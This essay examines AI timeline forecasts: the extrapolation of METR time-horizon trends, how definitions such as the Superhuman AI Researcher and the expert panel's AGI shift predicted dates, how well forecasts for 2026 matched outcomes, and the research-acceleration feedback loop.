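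Public data also exclude models that companies use internally but haven't released. OpenAI's chart included one such model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. Changes in release delays can distort a trend even if companies eventually release every model. Suppose a company finishes an equally large improvement every six months, but shortens the delay before release from six months to four, then two, then none. The four models come out four months apart, so progress seems 50% faster than it is. If the company becomes more cautious and lengthens its delays, progress will seem slower than it is.

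### The case for extrapolating anyway

These problems would matter more if another method were clearly better. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Doubling that figure every 3.5 months for a year gives about 52 hours. By the autumn, the best models could do tasks that take about a working week, so the simple trend did better than Cotra's judgement.

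It did so only because it was the recent trend. Doubling every seven months would have given about 16 hours, which is less accurate than Cotra's forecast. In January, a forecaster could reasonably have argued for using either six years of data or only the latest two.

*METR Time Horizons* instead reasoned from causes, guessing that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of the compute. If the time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September, it would have doubled every four months, so there is little sign that growth has fully returned to its old, slower pace. But given the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, the true growth could have been anything from none to more than sevenfold.

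There is also a general argument for trusting long trends. METR's data go back to 2019, so the trend already includes times when developers exhausted some sources of progress and found others. Someone who expects progress to slow because gains from reinforcement learning are running out needs to explain why developers won't find a new method again. The argument applies equally to people who expect an acceleration, since the trend also includes the productivity researchers gained from earlier software tools. It is weaker if AI takes over most of the research, because nothing in the record resembles that.

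Sarma and colleagues think that trends in compute and scaling laws are useful for prediction, but they find that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to show which methods are reliable. The success of simple trends therefore rests on a few cases. A detailed model of the research loop could in principle do better, because it can include causes that weren't important in the past. But its main quantities, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, are at least as uncertain as the slope of a trend, and published estimates of them differ by more than a factor of two.

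Extrapolation is most useful over short periods, when the choice of trend line matters least. The seven-month and 3.5-month trends differ by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 35 after three. A one-year forecast can reasonably start from the recent trend and adjust it only for specific reasons, but a three-year forecast requires a view about what is causing the growth and whether that cause will last.

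## How much do forecasts of general intelligence depend on its definition?

In 2026, two groups of forecasters answered different questions about advanced AI, and their central dates are about 23 years apart. Most of that gap does not come from the difference in definitions, although wording shifts some other forecasts by decades.

### Replacing researchers and outperforming professionals

The later date comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are forecasters with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance. The system must do this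 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

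The 2050 forecast is misleading if quoted without its condition. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The earlier date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. A SAR arrives roughly when an AI company would rather "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

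An AI system could replace AI researchers and still be poor at tax law, so SAR should arrive before the panel's AGI. But TED-AI requires more ability than the panel's AGI, because it must beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project still gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Most of the gap between the two forecasts would therefore remain if both groups used the same definition.

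The panel's other conditions may account for a few years. A company could keep its best model for its own research, so the model wouldn't be commercially available. The panelists might also take time to agree that it was AGI. They also had to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project's forecast excludes.

The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's revision. That estimate might have changed the panel's forecast too, but probably not by twenty years. Experts who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average rating only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, despite nine months of rapid progress.

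### When the wording changes

Wording matters much more in a long-running survey of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2023 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They explain that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability. However, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as asking when automation will become feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't affect either date. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later. Perhaps respondents think of surgeons and judges when they read "occupations", but of something more like a list of exercises when they read "tasks".

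The 69-year difference therefore comes mostly from inconsistent answers rather than a real difference between the milestones. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts pools the two questions and recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, because a single median doesn't show how unsure the respondents are. Reporting both dates is more informative, but pooling doesn't remove the inconsistency.

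Individual forecasters also change which event they are predicting. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. In early 2020, his median for human-level machine intelligence was about 2050. By that November, his median was 2030 for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. Because the event changed and GPT-3 came out between the two forecasts, we can't tell how much of the 20-year drop was a change of mind about AI progress.

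*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular abilities to human extinction. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters' dates change, puts all the forecasts under one definition of AGI, the automation of most purely cognitive work, but admits that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". This matters less for tracking changes in one person's forecasts than for comparing forecasts from two people.

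### Asking about the capacity to adapt

None of these forecasts is about when an AI system will improve its own capacity to adapt. SAR comes closest, because an AI that replaced a company's researchers could work on how its successors learn. But it could also work only on making training cheaper.

A question about self-improvement needs a threshold, and there is no standard scale for setting one. A weak version of self-improvement has arguably happened already, since hyperagents produced an improver that also worked in a new field. There is no accepted test for the strong version, in which such gains compound. Even much simpler milestones are hard to tie to a measurement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to forecast an Automated Coder, which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. They say it is unclear which METR time horizon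 would correspond to this, or whether any finite one would.

People who commission forecasts also usually care about consequences, such as lost jobs or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They can ask about those directly, without deciding whether a system's "self" includes its harness or the company around it.

A forecast also needs some way to decide whether it was right. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a vote of its panel, which is practical but measures opinion. SAR depends on a choice between a company's AI systems and the best researchers in the world, which no company is likely to face. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is easier to check because it specifies a rate of progress and a cause. But according to Cotra's summary, the acceleration only has to be "plausibly attributable" to AI, and people can disagree about what is plausible. The threshold also doesn't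 measure whether the models learn any better.

A question that avoids these problems might be: "Before 2030, will an AI system change itself so that it needs at most half as much experience to learn unfamiliar tasks?" It would have to state:

- **The system.** It consists of one model and its harness, and an independent evaluator saves a copy at the start. People may supply compute and block unsafe changes, but they may not suggest changes or choose the practice tasks.
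- **The test.** After the system has changed itself, the evaluator gives both versions the same 50 secret tasks, from several fields and unlike anything in the practice. Both get equal compute, and the evaluator counts the examples or actions each needs to reach a set score.
- **The threshold.** The changed version must need at most half as much experience on the median task, with no loss of final skill, in three separate runs of the whole process.
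- **The deadline.** The evaluator runs the trial every year until 2030. If it can't, the question is void, because otherwise "no" could just mean that nobody looked.

A second question could cover recursion by testing which of the two versions, given equal budgets, turns the same saved system into the better learner. Halving is an arbitrary threshold, so forecasters could also give probabilities for reductions of 10% and 90%. This would separate disagreement about whether self-improvement will happen from disagreement about how large it will be.

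### What forecasters expected of 2026

No forecast of AGI has been settled, so we have to judge forecasters by their answers to nearer questions. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that AI was making engineering about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only one part of the work.

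METR's later figure of about 2 includes causes other than AI, so it isn't quite comparable with Greenblatt's forecast. The AI Futures Project puts AI's part at 1.7, which would mean AI added 70% to the pace, compared with the 15–30% Greenblatt had expected. His forecast looks much too low, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, which would make the forecast about right.

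If Greenblatt's forecast was wrong, the mistake was probably in how fast uplift would grow, not in how uplift affects progress. In Cotra's calculation, an uplift of 10 roughly doubles progress, and an uplift of 1.6 gives a progress multiplier of 1.13 to 1.18, close to Redwood's own figure. By April, Greenblatt (2026) had already raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

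The speed-up surprised forecasters with shorter timelines too. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* was more cautious, giving only a 15% chance that AI systems limited to eight-hour tasks would more than double the pace of progress. That prediction may still be right, because by the time METR reported a doubling, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks about a working week long and so may have passed the eight-hour limit.

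The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. Its median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts also expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Their year-end forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, a pace that would reach eight hours in September 2027. Growth would have to slow to a doubling roughly every three years to reach eight hours in 2030 instead. The panelists may have expected such a slowdown, or they may not have checked one answer against the other.

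Forecasts of mathematics were much further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven set in 2000, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

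Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their group's scenario of rapid AI progress, an estimate later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it doesn't represent forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

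| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the pace of progress in 2026 (Greenblatt) | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, but uncertain |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (panel's experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
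| Pace of quantitative measures in 2025 (*AI 2027* scenario) | 100% | About 65%, later revised to 75% |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei) | Yes | Missed |

The same scenario can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027* had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. METR's estimate also implies that AI-driven acceleration is about five months ahead of the scenario, although benchmarks and other measures had lagged behind it.

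Forecasters do not always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62%, against 82%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals in its 2022 tournament failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or a rule that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so this result is weak evidence about forecasts of fast-moving subjects.

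Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This matters for the choice of definition because people have tended to underestimate AI at mathematics and software, which are closest to the skills that SAR requires. Their record gives less reason to think they are underestimating how soon AI will outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation.

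### Definitions, evidence and the feedback loop

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about the evidence. The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much new evidence can change a forecast when the definition stays the same. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, but by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

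People can also weigh the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz read METR's assessment and uses the same definition of SAR, but thinks SAR has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. Sarma and colleagues find that such disagreements are common even among people with similar training in the same organisation.

The remaining disagreement is about the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research. Only some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts of SAR include further acceleration from this loop.

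| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR | Includes further acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | No |
| Simulate AI progress, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up today | February 2027 | Yes |

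The simulation predicts SAR five to seven months earlier than the most similar method without the loop. Part of that difference comes from assuming that AI already has better research taste, so the loop accounts for less than the full five to seven months. Someone who doubts the loop could therefore still expect SAR within a year or two.

The loop matters much more for the time between SAR and TED-AI. If automated researchers keep speeding up their own progress, SAR could lead to TED-AI within months, and a forecaster's dates for the two would be close. If the loop weakens, or if AI needs years of data from hospitals and courtrooms to master other professions, the two could be decades apart. A forecaster could then expect, without contradiction, that AI will replace AI researchers in 2027 but won't outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation until 2050.
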